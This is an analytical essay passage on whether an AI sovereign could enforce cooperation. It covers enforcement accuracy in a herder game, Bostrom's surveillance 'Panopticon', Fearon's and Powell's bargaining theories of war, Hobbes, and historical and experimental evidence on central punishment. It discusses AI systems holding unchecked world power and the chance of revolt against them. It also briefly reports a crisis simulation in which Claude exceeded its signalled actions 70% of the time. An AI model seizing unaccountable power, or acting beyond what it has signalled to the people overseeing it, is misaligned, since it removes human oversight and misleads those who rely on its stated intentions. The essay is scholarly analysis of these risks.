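Better information would allow lighter penalties and could mean fewer wrongful ones. The smallest fine that works is 1/(y − x), which falls as the gap between the two probabilities widens. At that fine, an innocent herder loses x/(y − x) on average, which depends only on the ratio of y to x. He loses half a unit if the enforcer is three times as likely to fine an overgrazer as an innocent herder, and about a hundredth of a unit if it is a hundred times as likely. A perfectly informed AI could set the fine just above the gain from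 overgrazing and never have to collect it.

In this game, however, raising accuracy from 75% to 100% gains each herder only half a unit out of a possible 10. Most of the benefit comes from having an adequate enforcer at all, which a human government might provide. Superhuman accuracy is worth more when the temptation is larger, because the fine and the innocent herder's loss grow in proportion to it. It is worth most when penalties are capped, because whether cooperation is possible may then depend on how well informed the enforcer is.

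Better evidence does not guarantee fewer wrongful fines either. The economist Yves Oytana studied how the accuracy of evidence affects the balance between false convictions and false acquittals, and found that under some conditions the rate of false convictions that best deters crime rises with accuracy. The herders' case shows how this might happen. Suppose a single camera catches one overgrazer in five and never accuses anyone wrongly. A fine just above 5 is enough to deter overgrazing, and no innocent herder pays it. The enforcer then adds sensors that catch 90% of overgrazers but also implicate 10% of innocent herders. It can now cut the fine to just over 1.25, but innocent herders lose an average of about 0.125 each. The enforcer would use the sensors if it wanted the lightest possible penalties, but would rely on the camera alone if it cared most about the innocent.

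### What information does not settle

In the game, the grazing limit is given. An AI might measure the growth of the grass far better than any official, and so avoid setting the limit too high or too low by mistake. But the right limit also depends on how much future seasons matter compared with this one. Ostrom noted that even a sole private owner will overuse the meadow if he gives the future little enough weight. Accurate enforcement doesn't correct a bad limit, because the herders would obey a rule twice as strict as the meadow needed as long as the expected penalty exceeded their gain from breaking it.

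Dividing the meadow equally is another assumption. The enforcer could let one herder graze three-quarters of the animals, earning him perhaps 15 units and his neighbour 5, and fine either of them for exceeding his share. Both would still do better than with no enforcer. Measuring the grass would not show whether this was fair, or whether a herder with a larger family or an older claim to the land should get more.

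The enforcer could also take much of the gain for itself. If it charges each herder a flat fee, whatever he does, the fee lowers all his payoffs by the same amount. His best choice therefore doesn't change, and F(y − x) > 1 is still the condition for cooperation. With a perfect enforcer and a fee of 9, the herders would keep 1 unit each. With a fee of 12, they would still restrain themselves, even though they would be worse off than with no enforcement. Their obedience therefore doesn't show that they benefit from the enforcer.

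In another of Ostrom's games, two herders negotiate their own contract and hire someone to enforce it. Some communities do govern shared resources themselves, as the fishers of Alanya in Turkey did. In the game, either herder can veto the contract, and neither would accept a fee of 10 or more per herder, because he could do at least as well without an enforcer. An AI sovereign's subjects would have no such veto, so only its own aims would limit what it took.

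Ostrom also cited Stillman's observation that people who want a strong ruler to protect shared resources implicitly assume the ruler will be a wise, ecologically aware altruist, while treating the users as short-sighted and selfish. Proponents of an AI sovereign draw a similar contrast in their third and fourth premises. The herder game doesn't support this contrast, because it leaves out the enforcer's motives.

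### The surveillance that accuracy requires

An enforcer can sometimes improve its accuracy by choosing rules that are easy to check. Ostrom contrasted quotas, which somebody has to measure for every user, with the opening and closing dates that Swiss and Japanese villagers set for their mountain commons. Anyone using the land out of season is plainly breaking the rule. Easy-to-check rules won't help if a dangerous act looks like a harmless one until it is too late. A person making a biological weapon, for example, might use much the same equipment as any other biologist.

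In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considered what it would take to stop such acts. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, but the urn may also hold a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He imagined, for example, that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery.

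Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably detect and stop illegal acts by individuals and small groups, the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and people have a wide range of motives, with a few willing to destroy civilisation even if doing so left them much worse off. Bostrom defined devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He regarded the hypothesis as an open question, but thought it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

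The herders' enforcer relies on people caring about the fine, so it could not deter those who want destruction whatever happens to them, even if they were certain to be caught. Bostrom thought it plausible that more than one person in a million is like this, which would mean over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. An enforcer would have to stop them before they acted, so it would need to recognise preparations for a crime as well as identify criminals afterwards.

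Many collective-action problems require much less. Bostrom gave the example of greenhouse gas emissions. These build up slowly, so governments can penalise polluters later, and it does not matter much if a few escape punishment. The same is true of the herders, because one bad season would not destroy the world.

For the extreme case, Bostrom described a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" round the neck. The tag has cameras and microphones pointing in every direction and continuously uploads encrypted video and sound. AI software classifies what the wearer is doing with his hands and what objects are nearby. If something looks suspicious, an officer at a monitoring station watches the feed and may speak to the wearer, ask for a better view, or send a drone or a police unit. People can take off the tag only in places with enough sensors of their own, which include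 most buildings and vehicles. People could no longer hide what they typed by encrypting it, because the cameras would record them typing. Bostrom calculated that at about $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone alive would cost less than 1% of world output.

The tags would have to be far more accurate than the herders' enforcer, so better information would help here, though it hardly helps the herders. Even if the tags identified all 8,000 people in Bostrom's estimate and wrongly implicated only one innocent person in 10,000, they would implicate about 800,000 innocent people, a hundred for every real plotter. Bostrom thought that after a few great cities had been destroyed, the public would probably support locking up innocent people in that proportion. His officers would usually begin with a question instead of an arrest, which makes a false alarm much less harmful.

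But this scheme does not require the AI to rule. Bostrom's software looks for suspicious behaviour, while human officers decide what to do about it and other people watch the officers. The case for letting the AI decide instead still depends on the third premise, and in particular on the danger that officials would abuse the system.

Bostrom warned that building such a system and keeping it on standby would create "turnkey totalitarianism", which somebody could later switch on. He suggested "structured transparency" as a possible safeguard, under which the system would operate only with the permission of several independent parties, and each decision-maker would receive only the information they legitimately needed. This safeguard suits a human government better than an AI sovereign, because an AI that needed other parties' permission would not have final authority.

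Bostrom did not say whether the benefits of this would outweigh the dangers. He later told the newspaper Cherwell that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance" but describes what it would take to have a general ability to stabilise civilisation against such inventions.

### Problems that need only a signal

Some problems of cooperation require no punishment. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road don't care whether they keep left or right, as long as they both do the same. This is a pure coordination game. Once someone they both trust has said "left", neither driver gains by going right, so the announcement needs no enforcement.

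The stag hunt is slightly harder. In Long's version, two hunters get 4 units each if they hunt a stag together, and 1 each if they both hunt hares. If only one hunts the stag, he gets nothing and the hare hunter gets 3. A hunter does best to hunt the stag if he thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. A promise from the other hunter is weak evidence, because a hunter who plans to hunt hares gets 3 instead of 1 if the other believes his promise and hunts the stag. A third party that knew both hunters' plans and had no interest in the result could give each better evidence of what the other will do.

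An AI adviser with a record of telling the truth could do this without power over anyone. Ostrom noted that games of this kind describe some shared resources better than the prisoner's dilemma does. But the herders would need more than an adviser, because each would gain a unit by overgrazing even if he were certain the other would hold back.

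## How an enforcer could prevent wars and arms races

The herders overgraze because each gains by it, whatever the other does. War is harder to explain, because it destroys things the two sides could have shared. If war harms both sides, some settlement should suit both better than fighting. The political scientist James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, called this the central puzzle about war. Many theorists had blamed war on the lack of a higher authority to prevent it, but Fearon replied that this doesn't explain why the two sides fail to settle. An AI sovereign would have to remove whatever prevents a settlement.

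### The bargaining range

Suppose states A and B dispute a territory worth 1 to each of them. A would win a war with probability p, the winner would take the whole territory, and fighting would cost A an amount a and B an amount b. War is worth p − a to A on average, so A prefers any settlement that gives it a larger share than that. War is worth 1 − p − b to B, so B prefers any settlement that leaves A with less than p + b. Both sides therefore prefer a settlement to war if it gives A a share between p − a and p + b. Fearon calls this the bargaining range. Its width is a + b, the total cost of the war.

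In Fearon's example, two players can either agree on how to divide $100 or each pay $20 to fight for all of it, with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth an average of $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each at least $31. This holds if the players don't like gambling for its own sake and can divide the prize as finely as they wish.

These settlements need not be fair. If A is nine times as likely to win as B, and each side would lose the equivalent of 0.2 of the territory's value by fighting, B will concede at least 0.7 of the territory even if A has no right to any of it. An AI sovereign that made war impossible would also remove the threat that sets these terms. The sovereign would need another basis for division, and strong states would often lose by the change.

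### Secrets and bluffs

Fearon's first explanation for war is that each side knows things the other doesn't and has reason to lie about them. If both players are sure they will win, each expects $80 from fighting, and no division of $100 can give them both that much.

War can also break out between sides that agree about their chances. Suppose A will make a single demand, each side has an even chance of winning, and A's cost is still $20, but A thinks B's cost is equally likely to be $5 or $40. If A demands $55, B accepts in either case, because the remaining $45 is at least as much as B could expect from fighting. If A demands $90, B accepts if its cost is $40 but fights if its cost is $5, and war is worth $30 to A. The larger demand brings A $60 on average, so a rational A makes it and accepts a 50% chance of war. B can't prevent this by announcing its cost, because it would claim a cost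 of $5 even if its cost were $40, in order to keep $45 instead of $10.

In July 1914 Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders discounted the warnings because they knew Russia had reason to bluff. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russia refused to make real concessions because it was confident of winning, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a 50 percent chance if it attacked immediately. Japan had much better intelligence about the two armies, but explaining how it planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work. States can make a threat more believable by mobilising troops, but this works partly because it creates a real risk of war.

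An AI that both sides trusted could inspect their forces in confidence and publish only the odds. In the dollar example, if it also revealed B's cost, A would know whether to demand $55 or $90, B would accept, and there would be no war. But A's average would rise from $60 to $72.50 while B gained nothing. This shows why a state might refuse inspection, although the example exaggerates the imbalance by letting A make the only offer. A sovereign could insist on inspection, but it would probably find it easier to count a country's missiles than to learn how many deaths its leaders would accept, which the leaders may not know themselves.

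Better information does not always make peace more likely. Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, points out that Britain became more willing to fight Germany as it learned more about Hitler's aims. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he saw no way of accommodating Hitler if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east. An AI that had revealed those aims in 1936 might only have made the war start sooner. According to *War Is in the Error Term*, Fearon's conditions are necessary but not sufficient for war, so whether a particular war breaks out is partly a matter of chance. An AI sovereign would therefore have to be ready to intervene in many disputes that would have ended peacefully anyway.

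### Promises that nobody can enforce

Fearon's second explanation is the commitment problem, in which a deal that would benefit both sides fails because one of them will have reason to break it. He imagines two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but who both prefer peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust a truce. The prospect of a long future together doesn't prevent betrayal, because the victim would be dead and unable to retaliate.

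States would be in this position if striking first gave them a large enough advantage. Suppose either of two equal states would win with probability 0.8 if it struck first, and war would do each of them harm equal to 0.2 of the territory's value. A surprise attack is then worth 0.6, so each state needs at least 0.6 of the territory to hold back, and there isn't enough for both. An equal split gives each 0.5, so an enforcer could protect it with an expected penalty of just over 0.1 for attacking, as long as each state trusted the other to hold back. If a state expected an attack, the penalty would have to exceed 0.3, because attacking at the same time would raise its chance of winning from 0.2 to 0.5.

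Fearon doubts that this extreme case explains many wars. European leaders in 1914 thought striking first was a great advantage, but they had lived at peace with the same weapons until that July. He thinks such advantages more often narrow the bargaining range, which makes other problems harder to solve.

He considers preventive war more common, in which a declining state attacks before its rival becomes too strong. Suppose A and B dispute something worth 1 a year for ten years. If they fight now, each has an even chance of winning the whole 10 and loses 0.5 by fighting, so war is worth 4.5 to each. If A waits a year, its chance of winning will fall to 0.2. To keep the peace until then, B can offer A at most all of the first year's 1. After that, fighting would be worth only 0.2 × 9 − 0.5 = 1.3 to A, so B need not offer more than 1.3. A can therefore expect only 2.3 in total from waiting,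 compared with 4.5 from fighting now, so it attacks.

B would like to promise A better terms, but Powell's analysis shows that A could believe such a promise only up to a limit. In the second year, B could get 0.8 × 9 − 0.5 = 6.7 by fighting, so it would break any agreement that left it with less. That leaves at most 2.3 for A in the later years and 3.3 in all, which is still less than 4.5.

| Outcome | A's total | B's total |
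|---|---|---|
| War now | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| A waits and B later offers as little as it can | 2.3 | 7.7 |
| A waits and B later offers as much as it can credibly promise | 3.3 | 6.7 |
| Guaranteed equal split | 5 | 5 |

A guaranteed equal split would give each side 5 and remove A's reason to attack. Without a guarantee, A won't trust B to keep to the split, because after the first year it leaves B only 4.5 for the remaining nine years, and B could get 6.7 by fighting. An enforcer could make B's promise believable by making the expected penalty for attacking larger than the 2.2 B would gain.

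Neither state in this example is greedy or misinformed. Fearon stresses that the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept, not because it expects its rival to attack later. Powell shows that the danger comes from large, rapid shifts in power. If A's chance of winning fell only to 0.45, A could expect 4.55 by waiting, even on B's worst terms, so it would not attack.

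States have some remedies of their own. If B had other wealth, it could pay A slightly more than 2.2 in advance and still do better than in a war. A rising state can also give away part of what makes it stronger. European powers that gained territory often allowed their rivals compensating gains, and Fearon thinks this made the rivals less tempted to attack. But Russia before 1914 could not credibly promise to restrain itself in the Balkans once it had become stronger, and German leaders feared its growth. Fearon thinks this fear made Germany more willing to risk war but doubts that it alone caused the war, because German leaders hoped at first that Russia would back down.

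A decisive lead in AI could shift power much faster than Russia's growth did. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that rivals might not respond with preventive war, because policymakers with no experience of such a technology are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could credibly promise not to trample its adversaries if it gained such a lead. It concludes that this would be difficult if the adversaries were confident that the lead was coming and that America would use it against them, but more promising if they were unsure. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) is more pessimistic and argues that no realistic commitment between states can change their incentives when survival is at stake.

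An AI sovereign that already existed could enforce such a promise, but a race to build one might create this kind of shift. National AI negotiators would not necessarily be more reliable than human ones. In the simulated nuclear crises of *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Anthropic's model Claude exceeded its signalled actions 70% of the time at medium levels of escalation.

### Prizes that nobody can divide

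Fearon's third explanation, which he finds less convincing, is that some prizes can't be divided. The Franco-Prussian War, for example, arose from a dispute over which prince should take the Spanish throne. But the loser could accept money or a concession on another issue, or the two could take turns. Mafia bosses have apparently drawn lots for construction contracts to avoid a war between families. Fearon thinks the obstacle is usually political. Alternating kings, for instance, would have broken too many conventions for people at home to accept.

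Powell argues that indivisible prizes are really another commitment problem. Suppose two sides want a prize worth 1, and each has an even chance of winning a war but would lose 0.2 by fighting. War is then worth 0.3 to each side and a coin toss for the prize is worth 0.5, so both should prefer the toss. But the loser of the toss has nothing, and could still get 0.3 by fighting. Powell compares this with arbitration, which saves the cost of a lawsuit only if the loser can't go to court afterwards. An AI sovereign could toss the coin and threaten the loser with an expected penalty above 0.3 for going to war. It would need force and a reputation for fairness, but not great intelligence.

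### Arms races

A state that arms to protect itself usually makes its neighbours less safe, which gives them a reason to arm too. Theorists call this the security dilemma, and it resembles Hobbes's point about distrust. Fearon accepts that the dilemma may well cause arms races, but argues that it does not explain war by itself, because frightened states can still bargain. He traces the dilemma to the commitment problem, since neighbours would have no reason to fear a state's weapons if it could bind itself to use them only in defence.

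Even if deterrence works perfectly, the cost of arms can become a reason for war. Suppose that in the ten-year dispute A's chance of winning stays at one half, but each side must spend 0.1 a year to deter the other. Peace with an equal split is now worth 4 to each side instead of 5. War is still worth 4.5 if the winner can disarm afterwards, so both would rather fight. Powell finds this reasoning in a 1953 letter from President Eisenhower to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles. Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might force America to consider starting a war at the most favorable moment.

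A sovereign that protected both states would let them stop paying for arms, and peace would again be worth 5 to each, less whatever the sovereign charged. But disarmament would become harder to enforce as arsenals shrank. One hidden missile matters little among thousands, but it could give its owner enormous power if everyone else had disarmed. The temptation to cheat would therefore grow, and the sovereign would need either better inspection or heavier penalties at the end than at the beginning.

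### Why Hobbes stopped at the state

Hobbes saw that kings had no common power over them, yet he never proposed a world sovereign, and scholars dispute why. Krishna Monthathip (2025), in *International anarchy?*, argues that Hobbes was responding to the religious civil wars of his time rather than to war between states. Monthathip adds that people began to treat him as a major theorist of international relations only in the early twentieth century.

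The National Interest's *What Hobbes Really Said* argues that, in Hobbes's theory, people who live in a working state have much less reason to create another ruler above it, because the constant threat to their lives that made them submit to the first ruler has largely disappeared. Hobbes recommended defensive alliances between states, which he called "profitable for the time they last". The political scientist Stanley Hoffmann, whom Jaede (2015) quotes in *Nature and Artifice in Hobbes's International Political Thought*, argued that a Hobbesian state also has a domestic reason for restraint, because its subjects would no longer owe it obedience if it led them into wars of extermination.

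In *A Hobbesian Argument for World Government*, Sætra (2022) takes Hobbes's reasoning further than Hobbes did. He argues that states matter to Hobbes only as a means of protecting individuals, so anyone who accepts Hobbes's logic should prefer a world government if it would protect individuals better. He cites Russia's invasion of Ukraine and climate change as failures of the present system. He concedes that a world state might be too large to govern well, as Kant believed, and that creating one by conquest could be more dangerous than leaving things as they are.

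Hobbes's argument doesn't extend straightforwardly from people to states. He relied on people being roughly equal in power, whereas a small country usually can't destroy a large one. It can join an alliance, though, and if it has nuclear weapons it might not need one. A state also has no clear equivalent of death. It can survive terrible destruction, and it can disappear peacefully if its people vote to merge with another. In *What Hobbes really thought about war*, the philosopher Silviya Lechner argues that theorists exaggerate how much states resemble individuals.

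Nuclear weapons weaken Hobbes's reason for tolerating rivalry between kings, because a ruler can't protect his subjects' livelihoods in a nuclear war. But they make settlements easier to find. If two sides are equally likely to win and war would do each side damage worth at least half the prize, the bargaining range covers the whole prize, so neither would do better by fighting than by accepting a settlement that gave it nothing. The case for a sovereign over nuclear states therefore rests mainly on preventing rare failures that could kill hundreds of millions of people.

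### Glory, hatred and faith

Fearon deliberately limited his theory to rational leaders who act for their whole state, and he did not claim that it covers all wars. His bargaining range exists only if a + b is greater than zero. Suppose A's people value the glory of fighting at 0.3 more than their losses from the war, so that a is −0.3, and b is 0.2. A will not accept less than p + 0.3 and B will not concede more than p + 0.2, so no settlement is acceptable to both. The same could be true of a people who hated their neighbours enough to want them dead.

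An enforcer could restore the range in this example by imposing an expected penalty of just over 0.1 on A, but only if A's people minded the penalty. People who fight for their faith may welcome martyrdom, or think it a sin to accept half of a holy place or to toss a coin for it. A sovereign would have to disarm them, just as it would have to disarm the people Bostrom describes who want to destroy civilisation.

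Some leaders start wars because they enjoy the benefits while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses. Powell describes a related case in which a ruling faction fights because victory would help it stay in power, even though the country as a whole would do better to settle. An AI able to punish those leaders personally could deter them without making their citizens suffer, which economic sanctions rarely achieve.

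### Revolt against the sovereign

Once a single ruler governs the world, any further war is a civil war, and civil wars can be very long. According to figures Powell cites, 78 wars between states from 1816 to 1985 lasted about fifteen months on average. Of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 at least ten. These wars took place within ordinary countries, so they are only a rough guide to a revolt against an AI. But Powell's explanation for many of them would also apply to such a revolt. A temporarily weak government can't credibly promise to treat its opponents well after it recovers, so its opponents fight while they have the chance.

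Nobody could hold an AI sovereign to its promises either. If its power were still growing, people who expected to lose the ability to resist would be in the same position as A in the ten-year dispute. They might revolt early even if its present terms were generous. A benevolent AI would keep its word, but people would have to be sure it was benevolent before they gave up their chance to fight.

This danger disappears only if the AI is so strong that a revolt has almost no chance. Rational subjects would not rebel, because fighting would harm them and win them nothing. But with p close to zero, p − a is negative, so the subjects would do better to accept any settlement, even one that left them nothing, than to fight.

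## What history and experiments show about central enforcement

The best-known evidence that rulers reduce violence comes from the psychologist Steven Pinker's *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011). Pinker compared violent death in societies with and without a state, and attributed much of the difference to the state itself, Hobbes's Leviathan.

### Violence with and without a state

For prehistoric societies, Pinker used data from 21 sites where archaeologists had counted the skeletons with signs of a violent death, such as an arrowhead lodged in a bone. For more recent stateless societies he used anthropologists' records of how people died, and for states he used historians' estimates.

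| Society | Average share of deaths due to war |
|---|---|
| Prehistoric sites | 15% |
| Recent hunter-gatherers | 14% |
| Recent societies that combined hunting with small-scale farming | about 25% |
| The whole world in the twentieth century, including genocides, purges and man-made famines | 3% |

Pinker also compared annual death rates from war. They averaged 524 per 100,000 people in 27 stateless societies, compared with 144 in Germany over the twentieth century, including both world wars. The world rate was about 60, again including genocides and famines. Pinker estimated that the first states cut violent death roughly fivefold, although their rulers brought slavery, human sacrifice and savage punishments. Europe's murder rate then fell tenfold to fiftyfold from the late Middle Ages to the twentieth century, which he attributed partly to stronger kings and partly to the growth of trade.

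The anthropologist Brian Ferguson argued in 2013 that Pinker's prehistoric list consists of sites with unusually many casualties. If so, his 15% figure describes places where archaeologists found massacres, not prehistoric life in general. Douglas Fry, another anthropologist, pointed out that some of the "war deaths" among recent hunter-gatherers were killings of Ache people by Paraguayan settlers, who were subjects of a state. Archaeologists also miss some violent deaths, because an arrow through the stomach may leave no mark on a skeleton.

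Fry and Patrik Söderberg (2013) also examined 148 killings in 21 societies of nomadic foragers. Lone attackers committed more than half of them, and most were accidents, executions within the group, or the result of personal quarrels or family disputes. Few of these deaths resemble Hobbes's war of all against all, though a sovereign might have prevented many of them.

Rahul Oka and colleagues (2017) argued that population size explains much of the contrast in warfare between small societies and states. They found that the number of people who fight grows more slowly than the population. If, for example, the number of fighters equaled the population raised to the power 0.7, a band of 100 would field about 25 fighters, or 25%, while a country of a million would field about 16,000, or 1.6%. The share of the population killed falls in a similar way. After adjusting for population size, they found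 no significant difference between small societies and modern states at war in how heavily they commit people to fighting or how deadly the fighting is.

A citizen of a large country is still safer, whatever the reason. But if size accounts for the difference, a sovereign deserves less of the credit, except to the extent that only a sovereign can hold a large population together. The pattern also comes from groups that fought other groups, so we can't use it to predict what would happen in a world with only one group.

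In a newer study, Joerg Baten, Giacomo Benati and Arkadiusz Sołtysiak (2023) examined head injuries and weapon wounds in more than 3,500 skeletons from the ancient Middle East. The injuries suggest that violence peaked between about 4500 and 3300 BCE, when the first large settlements were forming. It declined over the next 1,800 years, as states and their laws developed, and rose again after 1500 BCE, when several of the region's great powers collapsed. This pattern fits Hobbes's claim that order depends on a working government, but it also shows that the decline in violence can reverse.

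Philosophers often justify the state by claiming that it leaves everyone better off than they would be without one. In *Prehistoric Myths in Modern Political Philosophy* (2017), Karl Widerquist and Grant McCall treat this as a factual claim and argue that the evidence is against it, because the poorest people in rich states live worse than many people in stateless societies did. They can accept that stateless societies were often more violent, because the average death rate can fall while some people lose a great deal. Those people have not received the benefit that was supposed to justify the ruler's power over them. Defenders of an AI sovereign would face the same problem if they promised a gain to everyone but could show only a better average.

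Pinker's comparison is also between societies with states and societies without them, whereas an AI sovereign would replace many states with one. No ruler has ever governed the whole world, and the great empires that at times kept the peace over large areas all had neighbours.

### People killed by their own governments

The political scientist R. J. Rummel collected evidence on the danger from rulers themselves, and coined the word "democide" for a government's killing of unarmed people by execution, massacre, forced labour or deliberate famine. In *Death by Government* (1994) he put the total at about 169 million between 1900 and 1987, more than four times his figure for soldiers killed in battle. He later raised his estimate for the century to 262 million, mainly by adding deaths under colonial rule and in China's famine of 1958 to 1962. He found that democracies killed far fewer of their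 own people than dictatorships, and concluded that unchecked power is the main cause of democide.

Other researchers think many of Rummel's estimates are too high. He calculated a middle figure for each regime from published estimates of varying quality, so an exaggerated source could raise the result. Tomislav Dulić (2004) checked his work on Yugoslavia and found that he had used unreliable sources and overestimated the deaths. The largest dispute concerns the Soviet Union. Rummel attributed about 43 million deaths to Stalin, whereas the historian Timothy Snyder, writing after the Soviet archives had opened, estimated about six million deliberate killings, or nine million including foreseeable deaths from hunger, deportation and the camps. Part of the gap exists because they defined killing differently.

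Even Rummel's highest estimate, 262 million people killed by governments, does not reverse Pinker's comparison. Adding some 40 million battle deaths gives about 300 million, or 5% of the roughly six billion people who died in the twentieth century. That is well below the 14% to 25% of deaths attributed to violence in Pinker's stateless societies.

Governments vary enormously around this average, though. The Khmer Rouge killed about a fifth of Cambodia's people in less than four years. That is over 5,000 per 100,000 each year, about ten times Pinker's average for stateless societies. The killing ended when Vietnam invaded and overthrew the regime. As Bostrom warned, no rival could overthrow a bad world ruler. If a hundred countries of equal size each have a 2% chance of getting a ruler like the Khmer Rouge, on average two of them will. If the world has one ruler with the same 2% chance, the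 expected number of deaths is the same, but they all come in a single catastrophe. The worst governments in history therefore matter more than the average one for the choice of a world sovereign.

A secure ruler might still have less reason to kill. The political scientist Barbara Harff (2003) studied 126 civil wars and regime collapses between 1955 and 1997, 35 of which led to genocide or mass political killing. The killing followed upheaval, and the risk was higher under autocratic rulers and under elites whose ideology excluded part of the population. An AI with nothing to fear from its subjects would lack a frightened dictator's motive to kill, but it would also be the most complete autocracy ever, so Harff's findings suggest both lower and higher risk.

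The Uppsala Conflict Data Program records deliberate killings of civilians by governments and armed groups since 1989. Its figures are more reliable than Rummel's because its researchers count deaths they can trace to particular events. But they leave out prisoners killed in state custody and people who starve, so their lower totals don't show that Rummel was wrong about earlier decades.

### Choosing to live with punishment

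Historical comparisons can't easily show that rulers cause peace, because peace may also make it easier to build a state. In an experiment, researchers decide who faces an enforcer, so they can measure the enforcer's effect.

In 2006 the economists Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach studied 84 people in seven groups of 12. In each of 30 rounds, every player joined one of two communities, received 20 tokens and decided how many to pay into the community's fund. The researchers multiplied the fund by 1.6 and divided it equally among that community's members. In a community of 12, a player who paid in one token got back about 0.13, so each player earned the most by paying nothing. One community had no punishments or rewards. In the other, members could see what everyone had paid and could spend a token to take three from another member or to give one as a reward.

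Many players avoided the community with punishment at first, but 93% chose it in the final round. In that round, its members contributed an average of 19.3 tokens and earned about 51, while members of the other community contributed an average of 3.2 and earned about 42.

In *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European countries. The original result held up on every test in five of the seven laboratories. In Oxford, only 64% of participants chose the community with punishment in the last round, and in Oxford and Warsaw, members of that community did not earn significantly more than the others. They did contribute much more than the others in all seven laboratories.

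These experiments are good evidence that punishment can sustain cooperation among strangers, at least for small sums. They are weaker evidence for a sovereign, because the players punished one another without a central authority. Players who disliked the regime could also leave it in the next round, which subjects of a world ruler could not do.

Peer punishment makes the punisher worse off, so people are tempted to leave it to others. Some players also punish those who contribute, out of spite or revenge. In *Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors*, Diekmann and Przepiorka (2015) found that players tacitly left punishment to the strongest member of the group, even when that member lost money by it. They suggest that central enforcement could have begun this way.

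### Giving power to an enforcer

Gross, Méder and colleagues (2016), in *Building the Leviathan*, came closer to Hobbes's story by letting players hand over their power to punish. Groups of five played 20 rounds, with contributions multiplied by 1.5. Each player began with a punishment power of 1, so each unit of money they spent on punishment took one unit from the target. Players could give some or all of this power to other members. Someone who received all of another player's power had a power of 2 and could take two units for each one spent, while the giver could no longer punish anyone.

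The researchers compared three conditions:

- 135 people could transfer power as they liked and change their minds every round.
- 80 people kept a power of 1 throughout.
- 135 people had power imposed on them. Each of their groups copied the exact history of transfers in one of the voluntary groups.

Contributions declined when everyone kept equal power. They rose slightly on average when players transferred power voluntarily, although ten of the 27 voluntary groups still failed. In the groups with imposed power, power was as concentrated as in the voluntary groups, but contributions fell at a rate not significantly different from that under equal power.

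This result may count against an AI sovereign that takes power without consent, depending on why it occurred. People may cooperate more readily with a ruler they have chosen, or they may simply choose better rulers. In the voluntary groups, power tended to go to members who contributed and who punished free riders. The successful groups were much better at finding such a person and keeping power in that person's hands. When the researchers copied the transfers to another group, the same amount of power could go to someone who had no interest in punishing anyone. An imposed AI that reliably punished free riders would avoid that problem, but people might still cooperate less readily with it because they had not chosen it.

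More encouragingly, the powerful players generally did not become exploiters. They earned less than the group average because they spent their own money on punishing free riders. But everyone could take the power back in the next round, so the experiment can't show how the powerful players would have behaved if nobody could.

Comparing elected leaders with randomly chosen ones can help separate the effect of legitimacy from that of concentrated power. In *Centralized sanctioning and legitimate authority promote cooperation in humans*, Baldassarri and Grossman (2011) had Ugandan farmers play a similar contribution game in which a single monitor could punish. Some groups elected their monitor, and others received one at random. The study had 1,543 participants from 50 producer cooperatives, according to F1000's *Legitimate authority?* (2011), making it a much broader test than one with a few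 dozen students. The farmers responded more to an elected monitor's authority, and Baldassarri and Grossman concluded that cooperation depends partly on whether people see those in authority as legitimate.

Their result suggests that an AI sovereign that ruled without consent would need heavier penalties, closer surveillance or both to get the same cooperation. The monitors had modest powers, and farmers who ignored them risked only a little money. Legitimacy may matter less under a ruler that people cannot successfully disobey, so the result does not show that such a sovereign would fail.

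Other studies give a mixed picture of central punishment. *Strike one hundred to educate one* cites a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many experiments, in which punishment by peers worked better than punishment by a central authority. The paper also reports that central punishment works better than peer punishment when group members elect the authority. The review *Punishment* describes an experiment in Liberia in which punishment by leaders increased cooperation only when the leaders received a flat fee, not when they profited from the punishments. This supports one part of the case for an AI sovereign, which would not need income from fines.

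Accuracy matters in these experiments, as it did for the herders. In *Information-sensitive Leviathans*, Nicklisch, Grechenig and Thöni (2015) let players move between communities and varied how well they could observe one another's contributions. In theory, players should choose a central enforcer unless observation is very poor. The experiment found that the enforcer's success depended on how well people could see contributions and on whether it avoided punishing contributors. *Monopolizing Sanctioning Power under Noise Eliminates Perverse Punishment* found that giving one player the sole right to punish when information was unreliable stopped the punishment of cooperators but did not increase cooperation. An AI might do better if it had information that these human enforcers lacked.

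### AI systems that manage people

Researchers at Google DeepMind have tested AI managers with human players. They first trained the managers on simulated players using deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network improves by trial and error.

Raphael Koster and colleagues (2022) trained an AI to divide money among players in a game. Several thousand people played online in groups of four, and in many groups one player started with more money than the others. Players chose how much to invest in a common fund, which then grew, and the AI decided how much of it each player got back. After playing under the AI's rule and a rule designed by humans, they voted on which to use for another round. The AI's rule won majorities against equal division, returns proportional to each player's investment, and a compromise that took account of how much each could afford. It reduced the initial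 inequality and gave little to players who invested only a small part of what they had.

Koster and colleagues trained the AI to win votes, so its rule reflected what most players wanted. But in a group with one rich player and three poorer ones, a rule can win by favoring the poorer players at the rich player's expense. The researchers warned of a tyranny of the majority, and wrote that their results do not support government by AI systems acting without human intervention.

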